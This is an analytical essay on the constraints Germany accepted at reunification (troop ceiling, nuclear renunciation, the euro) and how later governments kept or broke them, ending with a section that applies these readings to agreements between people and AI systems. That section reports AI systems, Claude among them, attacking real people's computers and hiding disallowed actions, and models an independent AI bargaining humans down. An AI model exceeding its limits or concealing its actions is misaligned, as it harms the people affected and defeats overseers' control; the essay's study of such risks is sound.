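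German support for a common currency did not depend on reunification either. Geppert finds that many representatives of German industry, trade and banking viewed it favourably. He thinks that Kohl probably also had German history in mind, since a customs union had come before the unification of 1871, and that Kohl hoped the currency would help unify Europe. Reunification even made monetary union harder, because it strained German public finances and contributed to the currency crises of 1992 and 1993, which nearly broke the system on which monetary union was to be built.

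The opposing case starts from the Community's failure to create a single currency in the twenty years after its leaders first adopted that aim in 1969. Guirao concludes that the chances of monetary union just before the Wall fell were as slim as they had been throughout those years, because the move to a second stage still depended on convergence. Geppert finds that some people in the Bundesbank, the finance and economics ministries, and even the foreign ministry and Kohl's own office wanted to postpone the currency indefinitely. Delay would have served them as well as defeating monetary union outright.

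They can also point to German public opinion. *Bundesrepublik Deutschland*, a survey of the country's European policy, reports that two thirds of Germans polled before the 1989 European election opposed replacing the mark with a European currency. Without reunification, Kohl might have lost the national election the next year. The main German parties had accepted the Delors plan, so another chancellor could have continued with it, but Kohl doubted that anyone else would have pushed it through. Even after reunification, French voters approved the Maastricht Treaty by only about 51 to 49 per cent in September 1992.

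Sarotte calls reunification "the necessary catalyst", but "necessary" is too strong, because a severe currency crisis might also have forced the governments to choose a date. The opponents' case is still convincing on timing. Without reunification, the most likely outcomes were another decade of promises or a later and perhaps smaller union, limited to countries whose economies resembled Germany's. Loth concludes, and Geppert agrees, that reunification was the opportunity to introduce the euro, and that the euro was not a concession Germany had to make in return. This fits Kohl, who wanted the currency, better than it fits his reluctant officials, who lost the delay they had been counting on.

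### What Kohl told Baker

People on both sides of the argument about the mark cite a remark that Kohl made to Baker on 12 December 1989, three days after the Strasbourg summit. The chancellery's record, published in the Bundesarchiv's *Dokumente zur Deutschlandpolitik* (1998), gives his words in reported speech. Kohl asked what more he could do than, for example, support monetary union. He said he had taken that decision "against German interests" and that the president of the Bundesbank, for one, opposed the way things were going. But he said the step was politically important because Germany needed friends. Some later versions have Kohl talking about "the euro", a name that European leaders did not choose until 1995.

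Those who think Germany gave up the mark in exchange for French consent to reunification read Kohl's phrase about German interests as close to a confession. Kohl knew the decision would hurt Germany, and he made it days after Mitterrand had warned of isolation. Those who think Germany wanted to reassure its neighbours emphasise the need for friends. They think Kohl was describing a lasting problem for a large country in the middle of Europe, one he would have faced even if France had asked for nothing.

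The setting gave Kohl a reason to stress his sacrifice. Baker was about to visit East Germany, and the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that the trip seemed designed to give the government there new legitimacy, which might slow reunification. Kohl did not object to the visit, but he needed the Americans to trust his intentions, and a concession is more impressive if it is painful to make. He had sounded happier on 9 December. *Horst Teltschik diary* (Teltschik 1991), by his foreign policy adviser, reports that he considered the Strasbourg summit "extraordinarily successful" that day. The two statements are compatible, since a decision can be painful and still worthwhile.

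It is also unclear what Kohl meant by German interests. His one example was the head of the Bundesbank, who was defending both stable money and his own institution's power. Kohl may have meant that the decision went against Germany's monetary interests but served its wider political ones. That would weaken the claim that he acted against his own judgement. The claim that Germany gave up little by accepting monetary union would still be doubtful, because he evidently thought he was giving up something that mattered. The record does not show whether he needed friends because they could obstruct reunification or because he valued their trust.

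### What a neighbour can learn from acceptance

Germany's neighbours could not observe its intentions directly. They could see that it had accepted limits, but how much they could infer from this depended on how free it had been to refuse.

Suppose a neighbour believes there is a 70 per cent chance that a state is well disposed, meaning that it does not intend to exploit its strength. The state is free to accept or decline a limit on its power. Well-disposed states accept 90 per cent of the time and ill-disposed ones 20 per cent. Among 1,000 such states, 630 of the 700 well-disposed ones and 60 of the 300 ill-disposed ones would accept. If the state accepts, the neighbour should therefore raise its estimate to 630 out of 690, or about 91 per cent.

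Now suppose that the state would lose something it badly wants, such as reunification, if it refused. Well-disposed states accept 98 per cent of the time and ill-disposed ones 95 per cent, so 686 well-disposed states and 285 ill-disposed ones accept. The neighbour's belief that the state is well-disposed barely changes, to about 71 per cent.

| | Well-disposed states that accept (of 700) | Ill-disposed states that accept (of 300) | Belief after acceptance | Belief after refusal |
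|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free to refuse | 630 | 60 | 91% | 23% |
| Under heavy pressure | 686 | 285 | 71% | 48% |

Accepting a constraint is evidence of a state's intentions only if well-disposed and ill-disposed states would respond differently. Both are likely to accept when they are under pressure or when they are giving up something they do not want. Germany needed little pressing to make its weapons pledge in 1990, but the pledge was still weak evidence of its intentions because it renounced weapons Germany did not want.

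Someone who cannot decide whether Védrine or Bitterlich is right about French pressure falls between the other two readings. If they think Germany was equally likely to have been free to refuse or under heavy pressure, its acceptance raises their belief to about 79 per cent.

### Why a forced limit can still restrain

A limit can make a neighbour safer even if it reveals nothing about the state that accepts it. Suppose well-disposed states never do harm, while ill-disposed ones do harm half the time when unrestrained but only one time in ten under an effective limit.

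A neighbour that has forced such a limit on a state has learned almost nothing about the state's intentions. It still sees a 29 per cent chance that the state is ill disposed, but the risk of harm is only a tenth of that, or about 3 per cent. A neighbour that receives a voluntary promise that does nothing to restrain the state sees only a 9 per cent chance of ill will. Its risk of harm is half of that, or about 4.5 per cent, which is higher than the first neighbour's.

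This assumes that the limit still holds after the pressure ends. The Treaty of Versailles capped the German army at 100,000 men in 1919. Germany secretly evaded the cap in the 1920s, and Hitler openly abandoned it in 1935, when none of the victors was willing to enforce it. A forced limit lasts only if something else comes to support it, such as an institution that is hard to leave or people inside the country whom the limit suits.

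### Choice and pressure together

Kohl could have wanted a common currency and still needed Mitterrand's demand to overcome the Bundesbank and his own finance ministry, so evidence of pressure does not by itself show that he acted unwillingly. One way to separate the two influences is to consider whether Kohl would have agreed without Mitterrand's demand, and then whether he would have agreed had he not wanted a common currency himself.

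The ceiling resulted mainly from Soviet pressure. Without that pressure, Germany would probably still have shrunk its army in the 1990s, but under no international limit. Without German willingness to make cuts, Moscow would probably still have obtained some limit, after longer and more hostile talks.

Monetary union needed both French pressure and German willingness. Germany could have demanded an exemption like Britain's, and a union without the mark would have been of little use to France, so French pressure alone is unlikely to have produced the euro. Without outside pressure, even a willing German government would hardly have accepted a deadline of 1999.

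Pressure hides a well-disposed government's good intentions from the neighbours who most need to see them. Such a government can show its intentions by acting before anyone has leverage over it, as Genscher did when he proposed a European central bank in 1988. It can also do something that an ill-disposed government would refuse to do even under pressure. Kohl passed up such an opportunity when he would not publicly accept the Polish border, which made him harder to distinguish from a chancellor who really hoped to recover the lost territories. Accepting the border would have lost him some votes, but a chancellor with that hope would have had to give up his aim.

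## Whether the constraints held after 1990

The Four Powers' rights over Germany ended on 15 March 1991, and the last Russian troops left at the end of August 1994. After that, no foreign government could respond to a broken promise by delaying reunification or keeping troops in Brandenburg. Later chancellors' conduct is therefore evidence about why Germany accepted the constraints, though only indirect evidence, because Gerhard Schröder, Angela Merkel and Friedrich Merz inherited promises that Kohl had made.

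If Germany accepted the constraints in exchange for unity, we would expect later governments to have kept only those that were too hard to escape, since the other powers could no longer withhold unity. If Germany accepted them to reassure its neighbours, later governments should have kept them even when they were burdensome, since they still needed their neighbours' trust. If the constraints demanded little of Germany, later governments should have kept them easily until one became inconvenient, and then looked for a way around it.

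On all three readings, Germany keeps a promise that it has no reason to break. In the earlier example, the buyer of a building promises not to raise the rent of the ground-floor shop. If rents in the street then stay below the old rent for thirty years, the shopkeeper never learns what the buyer would do if they rose. Germany's record therefore helps decide between the readings only in years when a German government wanted something that a constraint ruled out. There were few such years for the military promises and many for the monetary ones.

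### The Bundeswehr after the cut to 370,000

*Bundeswehr am Wendepunkt*, a speech Bartels gave as parliament's commissioner for the armed forces, puts the two German armies at almost 600,000 soldiers in 1990, somewhat more than the historians' figure of about 550,000. Germany had to reach 370,000 by the mid-1990s and did so. According to Bartels, successive reforms then lowered the planned strength to 340,000, 250,000 and finally about 185,000. The promise of 1990 explains the cut to 370,000, but the later cuts were Germany's own choice. With no Soviet army nearby, its governments wanted a cheaper force that could send small contingents abroad.

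That force still included nearly 37,000 conscripts in 2007, according to *Struktur und Einsatzkräfte der Bundeswehr* (2007), a statistical overview in the journal WeltTrends. Germany suspended conscription in 2011. The army kept shrinking until June 2016, when the number of career and fixed-term soldiers reached what BMVg (2017), a defence ministry publication, calls a historic low. By then the ministry had decided to enlarge the forces for the first time since the Cold War, as BMVg (2016) reported, but it could not find enough recruits. According to IMI (2023), a German research group critical of the military, the ministry postponed its target of 203,000 soldiers from 2025 to 2027 and then fell behind that schedule too.

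| Date | Soldiers | Share of the 370,000 ceiling | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 246,911 | 67% | *Struktur und Einsatzkräfte der Bundeswehr* |
| January 2013 | 191,838 | 52% | Defence ministry |
| June 2016 (career and fixed-term only) | about 166,500 | 45% | BMVg |
| February 2021 | 184,017 | 50% | Parliament's research service |
| March 2023 | 182,570 | 49% | Defence ministry |
| October 2026 | about 190,600 | 52% | Defence ministry |
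| Target for the mid-2030s | 260,000 | 70% | Government plan |

The 2021 figure comes from a paper by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages (2021), and the 2023 figure from the BMVg's *Personalzahlen der Bundeswehr* (2023). Defence minister Boris Pistorius said in October 2026 that the Bundeswehr was the largest it had been since conscription ended. The journalist Thomas Wiegold corrected him in *Bundeswehr-Personalstärke laut Pistorius im Oktober 2026 über 190.000* (2026), citing the ministry's slightly higher count for January 2013.

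For three decades, the troop ceiling did not stop any German government from doing something it was trying to do. A shortage of volunteers limited the army's size far more than the promise did. In hindsight, this fits the view that Germany gave up little by accepting the ceiling. But nobody in July 1990 knew that the Soviet Union would collapse within eighteen months, and Kohl would hardly have quarrelled with Genscher over 20,000 soldiers if he had expected to need so few. Germany stayed far below the limit, but this does not show that it was trying to reassure other countries, because saving money explains the cuts well enough.

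### The plan for 260,000 soldiers and 200,000 reservists

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Germany raised its troop targets. The government now plans for 260,000 active soldiers and 200,000 reservists by the mid-2030s. A law in force since January 2026 sets target ranges for each year until then. The ranges for 2026 are 186,000 to 190,000 active soldiers and 70,000 to 80,000 reservists with an assigned post. By the end of October, the Bundeswehr had more than 190,000 active soldiers and more than 75,000 assigned reservists, according to a ministry statement reprinted in *Personalstärke Oktober 2026* (Wiegold 2026). Pistorius concluded that if the trend continued, Germany would not need conscription for the foreseeable future.

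Critics call the plan a breach of the Two-plus-Four Treaty because its targets of 260,000 active soldiers and 200,000 reservists add up to 460,000, which is 90,000 above the ceiling of 370,000. Their argument has some force if the promise is judged by its purpose. Moscow wanted to limit German military power, and 200,000 trained reservists with assigned posts are part of that power. If Germany called them all up at once, it would have 460,000 people in uniform.

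Adding reservists to active soldiers, however, misstates what Germany promised. German governments have always taken the ceiling to cover only active soldiers, and the 1990 figures make any other reading hard to believe. Just before reunification, West Germany alone had a wartime strength of 1.3 million, including about 800,000 assigned reservists (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages 2018). If the ceiling had included reservists, Kohl would have promised to cut this total by more than 70 per cent. Yet he announced a cut of 45 per cent in July 1990, when he was looking for the most impressive figure he could give Gorbachev.

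The target of 260,000 active soldiers is 110,000 below the ceiling of 370,000. The Bundeswehr gained about 6,400 soldiers in the year to October 2026, and would have to gain about 7,500 a year to reach the target by the end of 2035. At the present pace it would reach the ceiling in the 2050s. A return to conscription could bring that date much closer, and is the most likely way the ceiling might one day keep Germany from having as many soldiers as it wants. Lawyers would then have to settle whether the ceiling is still binding after the suspension of the CFE Treaty.

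By that time it might also be unclear to whom Germany owed the promise. In April 2026 the German government adopted a defence strategy to build "the strongest conventional army in Europe". That aim would have alarmed most European governments in 1989, but the United States now wants Europeans to take the main responsibility for their own defence, and France and Britain are planning alongside Germany against the same threat. Of the four governments that took note of the ceiling in 1990, only Russia's has an obvious reason to hold Germany to it, and Germany is recruiting because of the threat from Russia.

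The limits in the former East Germany have led to a dispute. In October 2024 Pistorius opened a naval headquarters in Rostock, on the Baltic coast, where officers from other NATO states serve beside Germans. The Russian foreign ministry summoned the German ambassador and called this a breach of the ban on foreign forces. The German government answered that the headquarters was a national one with foreign staff attached. The distinction is narrow, but the parliament's research service had already reasoned that the ban applies to armed units and not to staff officers. The government was evidently willing to go as far as it thought the text allowed, but not to base an allied brigade in the region.

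### Nuclear weapons and the doubts about American protection

For most of the period after 1990, Germany had even less reason to break its nuclear pledge than to exceed the troop ceiling. American warheads protected it, and few Germans wanted any other nuclear weapons. Donald Trump's second term made that protection less certain. OSW's *Germany and nuclear deterrence*, an analysis from a Warsaw research institute, attributes the German debate about deterrence to worry about the future of American forces in Europe and to the Trump administration's hostility towards the European Union. In March 2025 President Emmanuel Macron renewed a French offer to discuss what France's nuclear weapons could do for its allies. Two earlier chancellors had shown little interest, but Chancellor Merz took up the offer, and in August 2025 his office and Macron's opened a regular dialogue on deterrence.

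Newspapers and talk shows also discussed a German bomb. According to OSW, the idea's only support among the parties came from some members of the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD). On 13 February 2026, Merz confirmed the talks with France in the journal *Foreign Affairs* and at the Munich Security Conference, and said that any arrangement must respect Germany's obligations under international law. A few days later he told a podcast that he did not want Germany to think about an independent nuclear force, citing the treaties in which it had renounced one. MIA's *Merz rules out German nuclear armament* (2026), a report from the German news agency dpa, names both the Two-plus-Four Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

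In the same interview, Merz said he could imagine German aircraft carrying French or British nuclear weapons in a war, as German Tornados already stand ready to carry American ones. This would extend the legal interpretation behind NATO's nuclear sharing to France and Britain. The idea remains theoretical. France regards sovereignty over its nuclear weapons as non-negotiable, and OSW expects the talks to cover more modest steps, such as joint exercises and short visits by French aircraft.

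Those steps followed within months. On 2 March 2026 the two governments set up a nuclear steering group to coordinate doctrine and exercises. On 16 July two French Rafales and two German Eurofighters flew together in what *French Rafales and German Eurofighters Conduct First Joint 'Forward Deterrence' Drill* (Satam, 2026) describes as the first joint air activity under the French initiative. The French armed forces ministry said that no nuclear forces took part. *Backed by France, Macron sees Germany as nuclear-deterrence 'vanguard' in Europe* (Höller, 2026) reports that Germany also briefly hosted a nuclear-capable Rafale at Nörvenich, near Cologne. Nörvenich is in western Germany, so the treaty's ban on nuclear weapons in the former East Germany did not apply.

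On 17 July Merz announced that German conventional forces would join a French nuclear exercise before the end of the year. *German Military to Join French Nuclear Exercise for First Time* (Flatoff, 2026) cites a report that the exercise would be "Poker", a simulated nuclear raid that France holds four times a year, and would take place in September. In Poker, most of France's nuclear-capable Rafales fly with unarmed missiles, refuel in the air and practise breaking through enemy defences. Merz added that Germany would take part with conventional means "for now", according to the South China Morning Post's *France and Germany reach nuclear deal as Europe builds up defences*.

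It is not publicly known whether the exercise has taken place. British fighters escorted French Rafales on a simulated nuclear strike over the Mediterranean on 20 and 21 October 2026, and both governments announced it. Wiegold's *Merkposten* (2026) reported on 25 October that, as far as was publicly known, Germany had not yet held a similar exercise with France. German Tornados had meanwhile flown to Italy for NATO's yearly nuclear exercise, according to ntv's *Deutsche Tornados trainieren nuklearen Ernstfall* (2026). German crews are thus still known to rehearse for nuclear war only under the older arrangement with the United States.

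The government has been cautious about nuclear cooperation. On 28 August it denied a press report that it might help to pay for nuclear weapons sites in France or Britain (ntv's *Bundesregierung lehnt Finanzierung von Atomwaffen ab* (2026)). In November it told parliament in a written answer that France and Germany were both fully meeting their duties under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (summarised in the Bundestag's *Verpflichtungen nach Nichtverbreitungsvertrag (NVV)* (2026)). The government's assessment of its own conduct is weak evidence of compliance, but the answer publicly commits it to the view that cooperation with France must stay within the treaty.

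Polls show that Germans view a German nuclear weapon differently from a European one. OSW collects the following results, most of them from a November 2025 Körber Foundation survey.

| Subject | Result |
|---|---|
| Germany having its own nuclear weapons | 82% against |
| Efforts to bring Germany under the French and British nuclear umbrella | 75% in favour |
| Europe developing its own nuclear deterrent | 64% in favour |
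| Relying on American nuclear protection | 62% sceptical |

The 64 per cent figure comes from a separate survey by the Forsa institute, and it is not clear exactly what those respondents support. A larger French arsenal that protected Germany would be compatible with the 1990 pledge, but a jointly run European force in which a German minister had a say over firing would be much harder to reconcile with it, because Germany renounced control of nuclear weapons as well as possession.

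Germany has kept its promise to forgo nuclear weapons, although, unlike with the troop ceiling, it has had some reason to reconsider. But Merz cited his own preference as well as the treaties, and four fifths of the public share that preference. OSW notes that Germany could probably build a bomb within a few years, given the political will and a great deal of money. However, the enrichment plant at Gronau makes only low-enriched uranium for power stations, and German companies make no ballistic missiles that could carry a warhead. Since Germany has all these other reasons to abstain, nobody can tell how much the treaty contributes. Its clearest effect so far is on the form of the debate, because a chancellor who wants nuclear protection seeks it from Paris and London, and can cite the treaty when asked why Germany does not provide its own.

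OSW thinks Germany's non-nuclear policy could change if transatlantic ties collapsed and the United States withdrew its nuclear protection from Europe. It could also change if the non-proliferation regime eroded while Europe had no workable way to develop its own deterrent. Even if Germany then left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Two-plus-Four Treaty might still bind it.

### The deficit limit that Germany had asked for

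The conflict came much sooner in monetary affairs. Waigel had never trusted the deficit procedure in the Maastricht Treaty, because ministers had to vote on every step. In 1995 he proposed a Stability Pact with automatic fines. The other governments kept the votes but agreed to deadlines and a scale of penalties, and adopted the Stability and Growth Pact in 1997. A country that persistently exceeded the deficit limit of 3 per cent of annual output would have to deposit 0.2 per cent of output plus a tenth of the excess. If Germany had been penalised for a deficit of 4 per cent in 2003, it would have had to deposit 0.3 per cent of output, or more than €6 billion, which could later become a fine.

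Germany's deficit was above 3 per cent of GDP every year from 2002 to 2005. Its economy had almost stopped growing, and spending cuts risked making the slump worse. In February 2002 Schröder's government persuaded the other finance ministers not to send it an early warning. In January 2003 they ruled that the German deficit was excessive and told Germany to correct it by 2004. By the autumn Germany was clearly going to miss that deadline. France was in the same position, and the European Commission proposed to move both countries to the last stage before sanctions, at which ministers set a deadline and prescribe measures.

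The ministers met on 25 November 2003. Germany and France could not vote on their own cases, but each could vote on the other's. To set Germany a deadline, the Commission needed two thirds of the votes of the eleven other euro countries, or 40 out of 60. France and Italy together had 20, so any third government could join them and block the proposal. The proposals against Germany and France both failed. The ministers put both procedures on hold in return for promises to reduce the deficits, over the objections of Austria, Finland, the Netherlands and Spain.

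The Commission went to the European Court of Justice, which ruled in July 2004 that the ministers had no right to invent their own procedure. But it also held that their failure to adopt the Commission's proposals was not a decision it could annul. The governments relaxed the pact in 2005. The circumstances that could excuse a deficit now included the costs of "the unification of Europe", which allowed Germany to cite its payments to the former East. Germany's deficit fell below 3 per cent in 2006, and it never paid a fine.

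This is the clearest case of a German government breaking a limit once complying became painful. It fits poorly with the reassurance reading, which implies that Germany would have complied in November 2003 to prove that it would submit to common rules. But the episode does not show Germany going back on a bargain with France, because France had never asked for the deficit limit and was glad to see it suspended. Smaller countries such as the Netherlands had the best reason to feel cheated, since they had cut their budgets to comply. Germany had designed the limit with Italy and other heavy borrowers in mind and accepted it for itself on the assumption that it would rarely matter, which is close to what the low-cost reading predicts.

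### Interest rates that no chancellor could change

Adopting the euro left Germany with an interest rate that was too high for its economy in the early 2000s. The European Central Bank (ECB) set its main rate at 2 per cent in June 2003 and left it there until the end of 2005. That was much too low for Spain and Ireland, where prices and wages were rising quickly. In Germany, inflation was close to 1 per cent in 2003, and the number of unemployed passed five million early in 2005. If the Bundesbank had still set German interest rates, it would very probably have chosen a lower one.

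Schröder's government thus faced two constraints that made the slump worse, and it broke one of them. It could keep borrowing more than 3 per cent of GDP without anyone's help, but it could not lower interest rates without a new currency. German attitudes to the two promises explain little of this difference, since the same ministers faced both constraints in the same recession.

The euro also gave Germany a trade advantage that its partners had not expected. German firms and unions held wages down for years while wages elsewhere in the euro area rose. The mark would eventually have risen and cancelled much of the advantage, but this could not happen against Spain and Italy once they shared Germany's currency. Germany's current-account surplus grew from nothing in 2001 to more than 8 per cent of output in 2015, and German banks lent much of the money to southern Europe.

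### Germany as a creditor

In the autumn of 2009 Greece admitted that its deficit was far larger than it had reported, and by the following spring nobody would lend to it at a rate it could afford. Ireland and Portugal soon needed help too. The Maastricht Treaty provided no rescue fund, and its no-bailout clause was meant to protect Germany from other countries' debts. But because the clause left countries with no right to receive help, each rescue had to be negotiated separately, and none could proceed without Germany, which was to pay the largest share.

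Germany provided about 27 per cent of the capital of the European Stability Mechanism, the permanent rescue fund that the euro countries set up in 2012. Decisions to lend normally require unanimity, and even the emergency procedure requires 85 per cent of the votes, which are weighted by capital, so Germany can block them. At the ECB, by contrast, the president of the Bundesbank has at most one vote. Since 2015 the central bank governors of the five largest countries have shared four votes in rotation, so the Bundesbank president cannot vote one month in five.

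| | European Central Bank | European Stability Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| What it decides | Interest rates and bond purchases | Loans to governments and their conditions |
| Germany's vote | One, suspended every fifth month | About 27% |
| Can Germany block a decision alone? | No | Yes |

Merkel and her finance minister, Wolfgang Schäuble, used this position to insist that countries that borrowed cut spending, raise taxes and change their labour and pension laws under outside supervision. This gave Germany a say in matters such as Greek pensions, which the Bundesbank had not had in the 1980s. In 2012 Germany also secured a treaty, known as the fiscal compact, in which 25 governments agreed to write a balanced-budget rule into national law, much as Germany had done in 2009. In July 2015 Schäuble's ministry proposed that Greece might leave the euro for at least five years. Greece instead accepted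 a third programme, on harder terms than those its voters had just rejected in a referendum.

Reactions differed among Germany's neighbours. Demonstrators in Athens carried pictures of Merkel in Nazi uniform. But in November 2011 Radosław Sikorski, Poland's foreign minister, told an audience in Berlin that he was beginning to fear German inactivity more than German power, a complaint that would have surprised a Polish minister in 1990. He wanted Germany to spend more to save the euro.

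The ECB, however, overruled its German members on bond purchases. It began to buy the bonds of troubled governments in May 2010 against the wishes of the Bundesbank's president, Axel Weber, who resigned the next year. Jürgen Stark, the German on the ECB's executive board, also left. In September 2012 the ECB's council announced that it would buy such bonds without a fixed limit if a government accepted a rescue programme. Jens Weidmann, Weber's successor, cast the only vote against. The announcement calmed the markets enough that the bank never had to buy any bonds under it. Two and a half years later the ECB started to buy government bonds from all over the euro area, again over German objections.

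Kohl's negotiators had obtained a ban on direct lending to governments, and the ECB kept to its wording by buying government bonds from other investors. The monetary constraint on Germany worked as France had hoped at Maastricht. A majority of the ECB's council decided for the whole euro area, and the Bundesbank then carried out purchases that its own president had opposed.

### The Constitutional Court's ruling of 2020

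Germans who had lost the argument at the European Central Bank took it to the Federal Constitutional Court in Karlsruhe. The court had said in its 1993 Maastricht judgment that acts of European institutions beyond their powers would have no force in Germany, but it had never found such an act. A group of complainants that included Peter Gauweiler, a conservative Bavarian politician, and Bernd Lucke, a founder of the AfD, asked it to rule that the bond purchases the bank began in 2015 were beyond its powers. The purchases had by then reached more than €2 trillion.

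The court first put the question to the European Court of Justice, which approved the programme in December 2018. On 5 May 2020 the German judges ruled, by seven votes to one, that this approval was so poorly reasoned that it did not bind them. They objected that the ECB had not shown how it weighed the purchases against their side effects on savers, house prices and weak companies, though they did not find that it had financed governments illegally. If the ECB did not supply such an assessment within three months, the Bundesbank would have to stop taking part.

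The threat was serious because the Bundesbank made about a quarter of the purchases. It was also an unusual way out of a commitment, because it required neither a new currency nor a government decision, only a court order for the Bundesbank to stop taking part. For a few weeks, it looked as if partial disobedience might do Germany much less harm than leaving the euro.

The crisis ended quietly, with the elected government choosing not to use the one way out of the constraints that a German institution had found. The ECB, which does not answer to national courts, let the Bundesbank give the German government and parliament documents on the ECB's deliberations. In July 2020 a large majority in the Bundestag declared them sufficient, and the Bundesbank continued its bond purchases. The European Commission opened proceedings against Germany in 2021 but closed them in December, after the government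 had formally recognised that European law takes precedence.

That choice is some of the better evidence for the reassurance reading after 1990, because no foreign government compelled it. Two weeks after the ruling, Merkel joined Macron in proposing that the European Union borrow €500 billion and distribute it as grants for pandemic recovery. Germany had resisted common borrowing throughout the euro crisis and could have continued to do so. But Merkel also had an economic motive. German exporters needed customers in Italy and Spain, and a breakdown of the euro would have hurt Germany more than almost any other country.

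### Did the euro restrain Germany or enlarge its influence?

The euro has limited German power over France, but Greece was in a weaker position. Since 1999 the governor of the French central bank has had a vote equal to that of the German governor on the European Central Bank's council, which has outvoted Germany on its largest decisions. Greece also gained a vote on the council, but when it needed money it had to accept conditions that Germany could veto.

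Some of that influence would have existed without the euro. A Greece with its own currency might still have run out of credit and had to accept its creditors' terms. The euro increased the influence because it ruled out devaluation, the usual remedy for a country whose costs have risen too far, and because a default in one member threatened banks in all the others. The euro also limited Germany's freedom by giving it a strong reason to lend, even though it could dictate the conditions.

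Kohl had wanted an arrangement that his successors could not undo, and the euro crisis made it harder to undo. When a Spanish saver moved money to a German bank for safety, the Bundesbank recorded a claim on the rest of the central bank system. By August 2012 these claims stood at about €750 billion. If Germany had left the euro then, it would have had to collect them from a currency area that its departure had thrown into turmoil. In 1993 the Constitutional Court had reserved Germany's right to leave if the union failed to keep prices stable. Annual inflation in the euro area reached 10.6 per cent in October 2022, but no German government proposed leaving.

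Every German government since 1999 has supported the euro, but leaving would also have been very expensive, so Germany's continued membership is weak evidence of goodwill, however often its chancellors have professed it. Only a government that wanted to leave would show how strongly the cost alone deters it. The AfD, founded in 2013 as an anti-euro party, came second in the February 2025 election with a programme that called for a return to a national currency.

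## What each reading implies for agreements with AI systems

In 1990 Germany's neighbours had to decide what to ask of a country that would soon be harder to influence. People may face a similar decision about AI systems, with the AI system in Germany's position as the party gaining power. People can grant or withhold wider autonomy, such as permission to act without human approval, to control money and computers, or to train the next system. While people can still switch AI systems off, they have the kind of leverage the Four Powers had before they signed.

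Researchers who study agreements with AI already borrow the commitment problem from political scientists' work on war. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) cites the hypothesis that fear of Russia's growing power helped push Germany, then the party losing ground, into the First World War, and that Russia might have prevented the war if it could have credibly promised not to expand its influence. The works on AI discussed below do not cover the settlement of 1990, so the lessons and parallels drawn from it are additions to their arguments.

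### One lesson from each reading

If Germany accepted the constraints in exchange for unity, people should settle terms with AI systems while they have leverage, and choose limits that will last after that leverage is gone. Choosing lasting limits is harder. A later German government could have exceeded the troop ceiling by recruiting more soldiers, but no chancellor could overrule the European Central Bank. An AI system's promise to limit its computing power resembles the troop ceiling if the system runs the data centre. It is closer to monetary union if a separate operator controls the machines and the system cannot get others.

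If Germany chose the constraints, the useful evidence is what it did before anyone had leverage over it, or what it did beyond anyone's demands. Genscher's 1988 proposal for a European central bank was better evidence of his intentions than Kohl's consent at Strasbourg was of Kohl's. An AI system might provide such evidence by reporting, unprompted, a gap in how it is monitored that nobody is likely to find. This evidence will be scarce because developers reward and penalise a system's behaviour throughout its training, leaving hardly any period before the pressure begins. The system may also have learned that volunteering information earns approval.

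If the constraints demanded little of Germany, accepting them was weak evidence that it would keep them once they became a burden. The troop ceiling never did, but the deficit limit did, and Schröder's government broke it. Similarly, an AI system that cannot break into other computers gives up nothing by agreeing not to. Its promise becomes informative once it can break in and doing so would help it finish a task faster. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's AI model Claude and other systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. A few cases like these are better evidence of how far a system respects limits than a long record of keeping limits that never got in its way.

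### A model of bargaining with a more capable AI

Some economists and heads of AI companies hope that people and AI will keep needing each other, so that both continue to benefit. Biologists call this kind of relationship between species mutualism. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) tests this hope in a mathematical model where people and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources. The model treats an AI's goals as a summary of what it reliably does, so the results don't depend on whether the AI has an inner life.

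| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | Share of the resources that people get |
| κ | Capability: how much of its own goal the AI achieves per unit of resources |
| θ | Independence: the fraction of its productivity the AI keeps without people's help |
| α | Alignment: the weight the AI gives to people's welfare instead of its own goal |
| δ | Fraction of their earlier welfare that people lose if bargaining fails |
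| γ | Loss to the AI if bargaining fails, as a fraction of what it could produce |
| p | The AI's bargaining power |

A bargain guarantees each side only what it would have if talks failed. For people, that could be less than they had before AI existed, for example because an AI had outbid them for land and energy. They might then sensibly accept a peaceful agreement that leaves them worse off than if AI had never existed.

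Mohseni's first theorem concerns an AI that gives no weight to people's welfare and shares resources only to keep their help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI has made resources four times as productive in human hands, so people need only a quarter of the resources to live as well as before, and that a quarter is also enough to keep them working. If the AI could achieve 60 per cent as much without them, it gains from any deal in which it gives up less than 40 per cent of the resources, so people can get their quarter. If it could achieve 80 per cent as much, it would give up at most 20 per cent, and no deal would leave people as well off as before. The AI's independence matters here, since raw capability does not enter the theorem's condition.

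The ability to do damage can also give people leverage. An AI that no longer needs people will leave them a quarter of what it can produce only if they could destroy more than that. The same damage matters less as the AI grows. A loss of 30 units is 30% of output for an AI that produces 100 units, but only 3% for one that produces 1,000.

Once both kinds of leverage are gone, only alignment protects people. For a fully independent AI with all the bargaining power, the weight it must give to their welfare is

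α* = κ / (κ + m),

where m is what people would gain from a little more of the resources at the share that restores their earlier welfare. In the example m is about 1.47, so the required weight is 0.87 when κ is 10, 0.985 when κ is 100 and 0.9985 when κ is 1,000. Mohseni warns that such figures depend on the units chosen. The rise towards 1 does not, but it does depend on the assumption that the AI's use for extra resources keeps growing faster than people's. If resources in human hands became more productive at the same rate as the AI, the required weight would stay at 0.87.

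### Promises, hidden strength and monitors

Mohseni models the commitment problem by dividing the bargaining into two periods and letting people halt the AI's development between them. Suppose each side gets 5 under today's arrangement, and a more capable AI would produce 30. Both sides would gain if people got 8 and the AI got 22, but once the AI is strong, it will leave people only 3. People who foresee this will halt development, so each side keeps 5 and both are worse off than under the 8 and 22 split. A binding promise of 8 would prevent that, but it would have to bind an AI that may later outthink whoever enforces it. Its terms also depend on each side's bargaining power when they agree on it. Mohseni therefore recommends building ways to bind AI while people can still halt its development. This theoretical argument leads to the same lesson as the price reading.

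An AI that cares somewhat about people can make this problem worse, because it gives them a better deal today, which makes stopping there more attractive. In Mohseni's numerical example, wasteful halts are more common with a moderately aligned AI than with an unaligned one, and they disappear only when alignment is close to perfect.

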